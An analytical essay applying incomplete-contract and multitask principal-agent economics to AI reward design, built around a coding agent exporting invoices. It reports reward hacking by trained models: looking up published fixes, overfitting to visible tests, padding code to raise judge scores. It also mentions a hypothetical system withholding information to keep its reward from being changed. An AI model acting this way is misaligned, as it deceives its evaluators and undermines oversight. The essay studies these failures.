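# Qualities that cannot be written into an AI's task specification, and why they get too little or too much effort

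## Background: handing over work on an incomplete specification

People who delegate work to an AI system want several things from the result, but the instructions, rewards and tests that steer the system usually cover only some of them. Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a language model that can read a code base, edit files and run commands) to let customers export their invoices as a spreadsheet. The company wants the export to work, but it also wants documentation so that its support staff can answer questions, and code that another developer can change next year without rewriting it. The agent's score, though, depends mostly on automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the expected output.

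Developers do train coding agents roughly this way. *CodeLift* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes the all-or-nothing reward for passing every test as a standard method. A survey of more than 50 papers, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), gives part of the reason. Running code gives a repeatable result, so designers can base a reward on tests, coverage (how much of the code the tests exercise) and records of execution. The same survey lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the aims that a reward must combine into a single number. Tests can check correctness directly and, with more difficulty, efficiency and security. They cannot check readability, because a program with meaningless variable names runs exactly as well as one whose names make sense.

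Economists call the company in this arrangement the *principal*, the party who wants the work done and whose wishes define good work. The *agent* is whoever does the work, human or machine. This sense of "agent" is separate from the one meaning software that acts on its own, though a coding agent is an agent in both senses. The *specification* is everything that shows the agent what counts as good work. A *quality dimension*, or quality for short, is any respect in which the work can be better or worse.

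*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) sets out a model in which each quality has two weights. The *principal weight*, w, is how much the principal gains from one more unit of the quality. The *reward weight*, r, is how much the reward rises with one more unit. In the invoice job, documentation has a positive w and an r of zero.

Often nobody deliberately chooses the weights in a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed is an obvious refinement of the all-or-nothing reward, but *CodeLift* reports that this share is an unreliable guide to how good a code change is. One function may have a single demanding test while another has a hundred trivial ones, many of which passed before the agent changed anything. The second function then counts a hundred times as much as the first, only because somebody wrote more tests for it.

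A quality is *contractible* if people can describe, observe and verify it well enough, with acceptable expense and effort, for a reward to depend on it. Otherwise it is *non-contractible*, and its reward weight is zero. A contractible quality can also have a weight of zero if nobody took the trouble to score it.

The agent uses these weights to divide its effort among the qualities. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" literally, even for people. For a language model, effort means computation, in the form of the text it generates while it reads, plans, writes and checks. Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget of it, so more effort on one quality leaves less for the others. The *first best* is how the principal would divide that budget if every quality could be rewarded exactly as the principal values it. *Under-investment*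 in a quality means less effort than in the first best, and *over-investment* means more.

Under-investment and over-investment are relative to the first best, not to zero. An agent that writes some documentation may still under-invest in it. An agent whose tests all pass may have over-invested in passing them if the company would have benefited more had the agent spent the last hour tidying the code. If the agent uses its whole budget, too little effort in one place means too much in another.

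### Three places where the task is specified

The specification of an AI's task is spread over an instruction, a training reward and an acceptance test, and different people control them.

The instruction is the request plus any standing text that accompanies it. In this example, it consists of the sentence about invoices and perhaps a file in the code base with a rule that agents must explain every public function. The company writes the instruction and can change it quickly.

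The model's developer set the training reward before the company made its request. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many tasks, this produces habits that remain when the company uses the model, even though it no longer receives rewards.

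Where no program can do the scoring, developers often train a second model to do it. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the usual procedure. Human evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score s, by assuming that the evaluator prefers answer 1 with probability

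exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula. If one output scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that evaluators will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The fitted score, again a single number, then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. It reflects whatever mixture of qualities swayed the evaluators, including any they could not have named.

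The acceptance test is the check that finished work must pass before anyone uses it, such as the company's own test suite or a colleague's review. The company also controls this test and can use it to reject bad work. The test affects how the agent divides its effort only to the extent that the agent can run it or read about it while working.

So the company may explicitly ask for documentation even though the developer's reward gave documentation no weight. What the company gets then depends on how firmly training taught the model to follow instructions that no test enforces. Because the company gives the instructions and the developer sets the reward, it is also not obvious who the principal is. Stanczak and colleagues allow the principal to be a user, a system designer or a company, and they treat a user's prompt as an implicit contract offer that the model implicitly accepts or rejects.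 The analogy is somewhat strained, since the user proposes the terms but someone else has already fixed the reward. For the invoice job, it is simplest to treat the company as the principal throughout and the developer's reward as something the company inherits.

An instruction can also move from one of the three places to another. Wang and Huang cite Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, who describes a workflow in which each agent failure leads to a new line in a persistent instruction file. In this workflow, the accumulated corrections periodically go into the model's training, so a written instruction can become part of the model's trained behavior.

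### Where the idea comes from

This way of looking at AI draws on two lines of work in economics, the first of which concerns contracts with gaps. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, dates his part in it to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman asked why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Their answer started from the observation that real contracts leave important things out. Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and it is hard to write down in advance what "pure" will mean. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, high-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. "Maintainable code" is similar, in that the company will find out which kind of maintainability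 it needed when it tries to change something.

The other line of research concerns jobs with several parts. Early principal-agent models, as Holmström recounts, dealt with how to get someone to work hard enough at one task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how an agent divides attention among several tasks, or among several dimensions of a single task. Pay in such a job both motivates the agent and directs their attention. A factory that pays by the piece, when it can easily count pieces but not judge their quality, may get more pieces but worse ones.

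The two lines of research address different problems. Hart studies what the parties left out of the contract and who has the right to decide about it afterwards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument requires only that some of what the principal values is harder to measure than the rest. It holds even if nothing unforeseen happens, the contract takes full account of everything observable, and the courts enforce it perfectly. For someone who scores an AI's work, Hart's research helps explain why a quality is missing from the reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's helps explain how its absence affects effort.

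In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield make the central claim that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." To avoid misspecification, a reward function (the rule that assigns a reward to what the system does in each situation) would have to give the right value to every action in every possible state of the world. Economists require the same completeness of a *complete contingent contract*, and economists and lawyers have long accepted that people cannot routinely write one. Nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes time, and some things are hard to describe or prove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward designers face closely similar obstacles, and should therefore aim for the best design available given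 that some misspecification will remain.

One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's two examples, a boat-racing video game, fits their claim less well than the other. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in the game, and it learned to score highly by circling around a few targets without finishing the race. That looks like an ordinary mistake, which a designer could fix by rewarding the system for finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that some misspecification is just bad drafting and say that such cases are not the interesting ones. The better example, which they take from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and, once in use, finds a vase in its path. If the reward covers only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase. Its designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but not for every object that might stand in the way. A flat rule against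 disturbing anything would also be wrong if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment and nobody cared about the vase.

They also restate the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. A designer thinks of "get coffee" as one task when it is at least two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Even a designer who sees all the parts can reward some more easily than others. For example, a self-driving car's speed and avoidance of crashes are easier to reward than its courtesy to other drivers.

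Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument makes "largely unavoidable" persuasive, since reward designers would have to succeed where contract drafters fail even with courts to help them. It gives less support to "routine", because a few striking cases don't show how often the problem occurs. On "predictable", they give the problem's direction (away from what the reward leaves out) but no way to calculate its size. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a later paper on reward design, credits them with reading the reward model as a contract and calls the work mostly a conceptual framework, which seems fair. The framework has still gained acceptance. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the problem of giving an AI the right objective as the principal-agent problem already familiar to economists, lawyers and political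 scientists.

### Whether an AI is like an employee

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the main objection to the comparison themselves. A human agent has their own interests, so the principal has to give them an incentive to serve the principal's. An AI system in principle has no prior interests, because its designer sets its goal, so it would seem to need no such incentive.

They reply that the designer sets the goal only through a stated reward, which may differ from what the designer wants. Once training on that reward has begun, the system acts to score well on it, even when this leaves the human worse off. They call such systems *weakly strategic*, to distinguish them from hypothetical ones that would rewrite their own rewards or resist being switched off. The agent in the invoice job need only be weakly strategic to neglect the documentation; it doesn't have to want anything for itself.

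The reply seems right, but it defends only part of the economic theory. In the classic model the agent dislikes effort and risk, and much of the mathematics concerns the tradeoff between motivating people and exposing them to luck. A language model earns no wage, so that part of the theory has little obvious application to it. The part that still applies describes how an agent divides a limited budget among several qualities when the reward weights them differently than the principal does. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that their analysis does not depend on the agent's aversion to risk. Wang and Huang drop both the wage and the dislike of effort and keep only the budget.

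A second difference has become more important since 2018. The box-carrying robot had no information about what people want beyond its reward. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and could probably say that people don't want their vases broken, or that undocumented code is a nuisance. That knowledge may not govern its conduct after long training on a reward that ignores such things, so an account of its behaviour has to allow for the influence of both the knowledge and the reward.

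### A worked example

The invoice job can be reduced to a few numbers. Let there be three qualities: tests passed, documentation and maintainability. The company gives each a principal weight of 1, so the value of the work to it is

W = 1 × q₁ + 1 × q₂ + 1 × q₃,

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the amounts of the three qualities in the finished work. The agent has 90 units of effort to divide among them, e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = 90. A unit could be a minute or a thousand words of generated text; nothing depends on which. More effort on a quality always yields more of it, but each further unit yields less than the one before, as the first paragraph of documentation helps a reader more than the tenth.

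Parts of this example are artificial. Few companies care equally about all three qualities, but equal weights ensure that any imbalance in the result comes from the reward. Treating "tests passed" as something the company values for its own sake also ignores the fact that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The number of qualities is a choice too, since someone else might split maintainability into clear names, sensible structure and absence of duplication. Wang and Huang make the same point about their own model and argue that its qualitative results hold however the qualities are divided, provided that the evaluation covers fewer of them than the principal cares about.

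The first best is the division of the 90 units that maximizes W. Predicting how the agent will actually divide them also requires the three reward weights, the exact rate at which returns to effort diminish, and a measure of how far the agent follows the reward rather than the company's aims.

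## How to tell whether a quality can be written into the reward

Six things can go wrong between wanting a quality and scoring it. The company in the invoice example can check for them in order, because an early failure usually makes the later checks pointless. For example, the company won't try to describe a quality it never thought of, and it can't check one it cannot observe.

### Six tests

The first question is whether anyone foresaw the quality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Read literally, it obliges the farmer to deliver even after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes an AI version. The team trains coding agents on problems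 from public software projects, where the original developers had already published a fix. In about 4 per cent of one model's attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent overall. The reward was for passing the tests and had no term for working out the answer. The team had foreseen part of the problem, so it had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. It still found that as agents improve, they discover shortcuts that people have trouble anticipating.

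Someone must then describe the quality without ambiguity. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) points out that the parties to a contract may be unable to describe possible situations in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to establish later which one occurred. A client who asks a decorator for a "welcoming" room has this difficulty. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of an AI training rule against "harmful bias", where the meaning of both words depends on context. A remark about a group's average income might be useful in an economics answer but harmful in hiring advice.

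People may be able to describe a quality but not observe it when the work is scored. A homeowner can say exactly what a durable roof is, but will only learn whether the builder supplied one years after the final payment. Maintainable code has the same problem, because the training program scores an attempt long before anybody needs to change the code.

Even if somebody can see a quality, the party that pays or scores may be unable to verify it. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) uses a standard model in which a buyer and a seller both learn what a product is worth and what it cost to make, but the court that enforces their contract learns neither. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. In AI, the person using a coding assistant often knows that it misunderstood the request, but the training program does not have that information. The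 Qwen Team tried to recover it by having a language model read 535,737 rounds of conversation between an assistant and senior software engineers and label each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and only 3.5 per cent positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request.

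The designer's options depend on whether a quality is unobservable or unverifiable. If nobody can observe it, the designer needs a new way of measuring it, or has to wait. If the user can observe it but the scorer can't, the designer has to get the user to report it honestly in a form that a program can use.

Checking also has to be worth the money or computation it takes. A publisher could hire a second translator to compare every sentence of a translation with the original, but would pay for much of the work twice. Scoring an AI's answers with a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria) can likewise take a lot of computation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source system that asks a language model about each criterion separately, so that its verdict on one doesn't affect its verdict on the next. With 26 criteria and three judges, scoring a single answer takes 78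 requests, and reinforcement learning involves scoring a great many answers.

The last test is whether the measure still tracks the quality after somebody starts rewarding it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair, which leads them to recommend unnecessary repairs. The Qwen Team saw something similar when it rewarded models for building web pages. A language model judged each page from its source code and static screenshots, and the models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

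In the invoice job, the number of tests passed meets all of these criteria except perhaps the last, since an agent can write code that suits the tests and little else. Documentation does better than its reward weight of zero suggests. The company can require an explanation of every column in the exported spreadsheet, and a reader can easily check that each one is there. It is harder to know, before customers start calling, whether the explanations help the support staff. Maintainability does worst, because the company can't yet say which changes it will want to make. A developer could reward proxies such as short functions or a lack of duplicated code, but an agent can satisfy those without making the code easier to change.

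### Why contracts have gaps and why rewards do

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts are incomplete and pair each with a counterpart for rewards. Their table, in slightly plainer words, is below.

| Why a contract is incomplete | Why a reward is misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Nobody can think of every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
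| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe the matter clearly, or the court cannot verify it | Non-implementability: the reward poses an unsolved learning problem |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap in a dispute | The designers expect a third party to fill the gap |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding, reward preservation |

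The top two rows correspond closely to the tests for foresight and cost. The third row's parallel is looser, because a court usually fails to verify something for lack of evidence, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use *non-implementability* to mean that nobody knows how to write or train a reward that captures what the designer wants. They note that this limit had already pushed researchers towards inferring the reward from people's behaviour, or from their feedback on a sample of cases. Better engineering can remove this kind of obstacle, so a quality that was non-implementable in 2018 may be implementable today.

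The remaining rows concern gaps that people leave on purpose. Parties who expect to know more later may prefer to settle a point then, or to let a better-informed adjudicator settle it. A reward designer also has to decide whether to refine the reward now or release the system and learn from what happens, weighing the drawbacks of delaying release against the harm that a misspecified system could do before it is corrected. The Qwen Team planned to revise as it went when it dealt with the agents that looked up published fixes. It added a monitor that penalized suspicious behaviour, then repeatedly inspected new attempts and extended the monitor's list of forbidden patterns during training. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of problems that the agent solved without triggering the monitor rose from 40 to 61 per cent. The same monitor supplied both the penalties and this figure, so a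 shortcut missing from its list would count as honest work.

Strategic gaps carry over less well from contracts to AI. One party to a contract may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal something. For example, a customer who asks for compensation for delay shows how much a delay would hurt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that designers don't bargain with machines in this way. Their term "adversarial blinding" refers to hiding from a network which setting its training data came from, so that what it learns applies in other settings. That is rather different from leaving a quality out of the reward. A closer parallel might be a developer who keeps some tests secret. The Qwen Team found agents overfitting to the tests they could see in 30 per cent of attempts, which is a good reason not to show an agent everything it will be judged on. "Reward preservation" refers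 to a hypothetical system that expects people to rewrite its reward and withholds information to prevent it.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, give a reason that is not in the table. They observe that parties often leave out of a contract events that they could easily foresee and describe. Including an event gives the parties less to argue about if it occurs, but the agreed outcome also becomes a reference point that can make negotiation harder in all the other cases. This explanation depends on two parties who bargain and compare, so it has no obvious counterpart in a training reward. It is still a reason not to assume that everything left out of a human contract was impossible to specify.

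### Does a quality need a description in advance?

The table puts "nobody can describe it" and "the court cannot verify it" in one row. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that a contract need not be limited just because something is hard to describe. Two people who can't describe a future product may still be able to forecast what it could be worth to one of them and cost the other, and how likely each possibility is. They ultimately care only about payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they can see them.

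The hard part is getting them to report the payoffs truthfully. Maskin shows how a contract could do this. A seller invests e₁ in research, which raises the product's value v to the buyer. The buyer invests e₂ in a component that lowers the seller's production cost c. Once both know v and c, the buyer announces the value and the seller announces the cost. The price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant k that they agreed on at the start.

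The buyer would like to understate the value in order to pay less. Suppose that it is really 60 and the buyer announces 40. The seller may challenge this, in which case the buyer pays a fine and must choose between no purchase and a purchase at 50. Somebody who valued the product at 40 would refuse to buy, but this buyer gains 10 by accepting and so exposes the lie. If the buyer had told the truth, the challenge would fail and the seller would pay twice the fine. The seller therefore challenges only lies, and the buyer, who expects this, has no reason to tell one. The same procedure keeps the seller honest about cost. The seller's payoff is then

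(v + c + k) − c − e₁ = v + k − e₁,

so the seller receives the full benefit of the research and invests the efficient amount. The buyer's payoff works out as −(c + e₂) − k, which is greatest when the buyer also invests efficiently. Nobody had to describe the product beforehand.

The main reply is that the parties can renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it could make a valid challenge fail by refusing the second offer. But just before the seller pays, the buyer and seller would both do better to cancel that clause and split the money. The buyer would then profit from a failed challenge, which removes the threat that kept both parties honest. Hart and Moore take up the criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which develops a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin,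 that model and a related one by Segal include so many possible situations that, with renegotiation, such a procedure leaves the parties no better off than having no contract.

Maskin and Tirole reply that parties rational enough for the rest of the theory could probably bind themselves not to renegotiate. They also show that the procedure works even with renegotiation if the parties dislike risk even slightly. A seller whose challenge fails enters a lottery with the buyer instead of paying a fixed fine, with even odds of paying or receiving a very large sum. The lottery is worth nothing on average to a buyer who is indifferent to risk, so the buyer has no motive to cheat, but a cautious seller strongly wants to avoid it. Both papers acknowledge that people may not be able to forecast payoffs as well as the argument requires.

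For a reward designer, the encouraging part is that a quality doesn't need a definition in advance if somebody can recognize it afterwards. Training on human preferences already relies on this, since evaluators pick the better answer without first defining "better". The renegotiation reply also loses much of its force, because a model in training can't offer to split a penalty with the program that scores it. (If it could, the lottery wouldn't help, since ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward and is therefore indifferent to a fair gamble.)

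The argument works only if both parties can see the value once it exists, so it doesn't help with a quality the evaluator can't see. It also requires that a party's choice between some further offers depend on that value, a condition that Maskin and Tirole say the standard principal-agent model violates. In that model, the agent has finished, the principal has the profit, and nothing is left to decide. A pleased principal and a disappointed one would make the same choice between any two further offers, so no offer can reveal which one the agent faces. The buyer's lie was detected only because the purchase was still undecided. By analogy, the company's opinion of the documentation is more informative while the company can still reject the work, because its decision then depends on the quality.

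### What language models can now judge

If a quality only has to be recognizable afterwards to be written into the reward, much depends on whether a program can recognize it. Developers increasingly use language models for this, so some qualities that no test could detect can now be written into the reward. The models are much more reliable for some qualities than for others.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with reference labels on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Its ratings of factual accuracy matched the labels in 87 per cent of cases. Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity were each rated on several ordered levels. On these, its ratings matched the labels exactly in only 38 to 58 per cent of cases, but were within one level in 85 to 93 per cent. It identified 70 per cent of the answers that were too short and only 14 per cent of those that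 were too long. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were about 0.17 too high on average.

The same researchers had two judges score three research assistants on 931 criteria that experts had written for 65 questions. The judges agreed on 78.5 per cent of verdicts. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was a moderate 0.53. They disagreed about 28 per cent of the time on criteria for critical analysis, and 14 to 15 per cent of the time on criteria for lists or depth. One judge cost five to six times as much as the other. Both ranked the three assistants in the same order, but only the more expensive judge found a statistically significant gap between the top two.

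Graded examples can help a judge. Five of them raised a judge's agreement with human graders on chemistry students' long answers from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. A smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically for that task reached 86.8 per cent.

A judge can rank whole systems well and still be a poor source of rewards. The Qwen Team had language models score eight models' attempts at 671 web development tasks, using checklists that averaged 26 items and covered function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. Their rankings of the eight models correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, but in head-to-head comparisons they agreed with people only 34 to 41 per cent of the time. Ties probably account for part of this, since guessing between two options would give about 50 per cent, but the contrast is still large. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes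 much of the noise from a ranking, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of each attempt. Random errors in those scores partly cancel out over a long training run, but a consistent error, such as failing to penalise excess length, does not, and the model in training can learn to exploit it.

Better observation can remove some of these errors. Screenshots of a page at rest can't show whether a menu opens, so the Qwen Team replaced its static judge with one that sees the page in use. A program plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries and performs them in a real browser, and the judge scores recordings of the session along with the code. When the team used this judge as the training reward, scores on unseen tasks were higher than with the static judges, and the code stopped growing longer. In a separate experiment, the team used it to choose the best of four attempts as training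 examples, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The definition of a good page had hardly changed, but working menus could now be written into the reward because the team had built a way to observe them.

### Why more tools bring more qualities

Judges may be improving, but they also have more to judge. An agent that can only write code has fewer ways to go wrong than one that can also query a database, browse the web and send email. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent uses it correctly, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes output correctly from one to the other. For example, an agent on the invoice job might use both the customer database and the spreadsheet correctly, but still copy private notes about customers into the spreadsheet.

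With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If a fraction α of them interact, the number of qualities is at least

N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and that the developer can afford two checks for each tool, each covering one quality.

| Tools | Qualities, at least | Checks | Largest share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 58 | 40 | 69% |
| 50 | 295 | 100 | 34% |

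Two checks per tool are enough for up to 11 tools, but fall further behind as more are added. Wang and Huang prove more generally that if the budget for checking grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered share falls towards zero as tools are added. They think budgets will normally grow that slowly. Connecting one more tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, but testing how it interacts with every existing tool takes more work the more tools there are.

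The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on α staying constant as the collection grows. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by arguing that α can't be zero, because nobody would combine unrelated tools. But α could still shrink without reaching zero. If each tool interacts with about four others however many tools there are, the number of qualities is T + 4T/2, or 3T. Two checks per tool would then cover two-thirds of the qualities in a collection of any size.

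The argument also assumes that each quality needs a separate check. But one program that scans every file leaving the company for private data would cover every pair of tools that could leak it, such as the database and the spreadsheet or the database and email. A judge that reviews the whole job could in principle cover every interaction. Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and answer that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge, so almost all of the qualities remain uncontrolled.

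That answer would rule out too much, because reinforcement learning generally ends in a single number. In their own model, the agent responds to a sum of qualities, each with its own reward weight. A quality influences effort if changing it changes the score, even if it has no separate score. They are right that a single number hides which quality was at fault, which presumably makes it harder to learn from. The more serious doubt is that a general judge may not notice a subtle fault between two tools, since judges often miss simpler things.

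Wang and Huang also claim that with enough tools, the total distortion of the agent's effort will exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. They rely on an earlier result that distortion rises as coverage falls, but the proof of that result shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Their model contains a counterexample. The agent follows partly the reward and partly the principal's own aims, as instilled by training. If the reward covered nothing, only those aims would remain, and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the principal wished. Rewarding a single quality would then raise coverage but make the division worse. A reward that covered everything in the right proportions would also cause no distortion, so distortion is greatest somewhere between no coverage and full coverage.

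We therefore need experiments to find out whether extra tools make an agent neglect more of what its principal wants. Wang and Huang propose a suitable one, in which the same model is given tool sets of different sizes and researchers measure the qualities its evaluation leaves out.

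## How to predict which qualities get too little effort and which too much

Once the company knows which qualities the reward covers, it can predict where the agent's effort will go. The agent will usually neglect qualities that earn nothing, but it often won't overdo those that earn more than they are worth to the company. Such a quality can still get too little effort, and one that earns less than it is worth can get too much.

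### How the agent divides its effort

In Wang and Huang's model, the agent spends eᵢ units of its fixed budget B on quality i and produces an amount qᵢ = g(eᵢ), where g has diminishing returns. Work on one quality doesn't change the amount of another in the model, but it often does in practice, since tidy code is also easier to document.

The *reward reliance*, λ, is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the reward and not the principal's aims as training has instilled them. An agent with a λ of 1 responds only to the reward, and one with a λ of 0 does exactly what the principal would want. In between, the agent acts on an *effective weight* for each quality,

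vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ,

and divides its effort so that the sum of all the vᵢqᵢ is as large as possible. Maintainability, with a reward weight of zero, still has an effective weight of (1 − λ)w. That remainder is the only thing in the model that makes the agent work on it at all.

At the best division, one more unit of effort must bring the same gain wherever the agent spends it. If a minute moved from documentation to tests raised the total, the agent would move it. As more minutes followed, the gain from further work on tests would fall and the gain from documentation would rise, until the two were equal. Writing g′ for the extra amount that one more unit of effort produces, this condition is

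vᵢ g′(eᵢ) = μ for every quality i.

The number μ, which economists call a multiplier, is what the agent would gain from one more unit of budget. The first best satisfies the same condition with the principal's weights in place of the agent's. With a hat to mark first-best quantities,

wᵢ g′(êᵢ) = μ̂ for every quality i.

The weights can vary. If more documentation is worth less once the support staff have enough, w becomes the value of one more unit at the point the agent has reached. Wang and Huang say that their results then hold near that point.

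### Why an unrewarded quality gets too little

The *distortion ratio* of a quality is its effective weight divided by its principal weight, Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ. It determines whether the agent spends too little or too much on the quality. Because g′ falls as effort rises, the agent spends less than the first best exactly when g′(eᵢ) is greater than g′(êᵢ). By the two conditions above, this happens when μ/vᵢ is greater than μ̂/wᵢ, or, rearranged, when

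Dᵢ < μ/μ̂.

The right-hand side is the same for every quality, and it must lie between the smallest D and the largest unless all the Ds are equal. If it were no higher than the smallest, every quality would get at least its first-best effort and at least one would get more, so the agent would exceed its budget. If it were no lower than the largest, some of the budget would go unused.

D is 1 − λ for an unrewarded quality and 1 − λ + λr/w, which is larger, for a rewarded one. Unrewarded qualities therefore have the smallest D, and the common ratio lies above it, so the agent under-invests in every one of them. This is Wang and Huang's Proposition 1, and it holds for any g with diminishing returns.

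The proof requires that λ is above zero, that the reward covers at least one quality, and that no reward weight is negative. The last condition may not hold, because a penalty for long answers may in effect put a negative weight on thorough documentation. Some of the effort taken away from documentation could then go to maintainability, which might get more than its first-best share even though nobody rewards it.

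Wang and Huang list the cases that their framework doesn't cover: work with only one quality, an agent that doesn't respond to its evaluation, and an evaluation that covers every quality. In the last case, no quality goes unrewarded, but the agent will still put too much effort into some qualities and too little into others if the reward weights them in the wrong proportions.

A model may completely neglect a requirement even when meeting it would take almost no effort. In *RLAR* (2026), which presents a system for building rewards across several kinds of task, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of three ready-made reward models. The instructions required answers to one set of mathematics problems to follow a row of hash signs, and answers to another set to appear inside a box. The trained models put every answer in a box and scored 0.00 on the first set. *RLAR*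 attributes this to reward models that did not account for a small requirement in the instructions. The score is probably weak evidence of the trained models' arithmetic ability, since a correct answer in the wrong place also scored zero.

### The invoice job in numbers

In the invoice job, suppose the developer has added a judge that scores documentation, which raises documentation's reward weight from 0 to 1.2. The reward weight is 2 for tests passed and 0 for maintainability. The company still values all three qualities at 1. Let λ be 0.5, and let the amount of each quality be the square root of the effort spent on it.

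For the square root, g′(e) is 1/(2√e). Returns are then equal when √eᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The squares are 2.25, 1.21 and 0.25, which add up to 3.71, so tests passed gets 2.25/3.71 of the 90 units.

| Quality | w | r | Effective weight | Effort | First-best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 54.6 | 30 |
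| Documentation | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 29.4 | 30 |
| Maintainability | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 30 |

The work is worth √54.6 + √29.4 + √6.1, or about 15.3, to the company, compared with 3√30, or about 16.4, in the first best. The loss is only 7 per cent, even though maintainability gets a fifth of the effort it should. Because of diminishing returns, a fifth of the effort still produces 45 per cent of the maintainability, and the extra work on tests offsets part of the remaining loss.

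A company that looked only at the total might therefore decide that little was wrong. The developer who has to change the export next year would disagree, because it has less than half of the intended maintainability. The sum W is based on the assumption that more of one quality can make up for less of another, and how much the shortfall matters depends on that assumption. The assumption fails for a program that passes every test but leaks customers' bank details.

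### When a rewarded quality gets too much

Documentation in this example contradicts Wang and Huang's Corollary 1, under which the agent over-invests in a rewarded quality exactly when its reward weight exceeds its principal weight. Documentation has a reward weight of 1.2 and a principal weight of 1, yet it gets 29.4 units instead of 30.

The corollary in effect compares D with 1. The right comparison is with μ/μ̂, the ratio of the two multipliers. When output is the square root of effort, this ratio is the length of the list of effective weights divided by the length of the list of principal weights, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Here that gives

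√3.71 / √3 ≈ 1.11.

Documentation's D of 1.1 is just below this threshold. With the other weights unchanged, documentation would need a reward weight of about 1.24 to get its full 30 units.

The corollary can't be right in general. If the reward weight exceeded the principal weight for every quality, the corollary would imply that the agent over-invests in all of them, which is impossible with a fixed budget. Whether r is larger than w also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. For an agent with a λ of 1, doubling all the reward weights doubles every D but leaves the division of effort unchanged. Some training methods remove such a change before it reaches the model. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in common use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from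 each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Doubling every reward also doubles the spread, so the result is the same.

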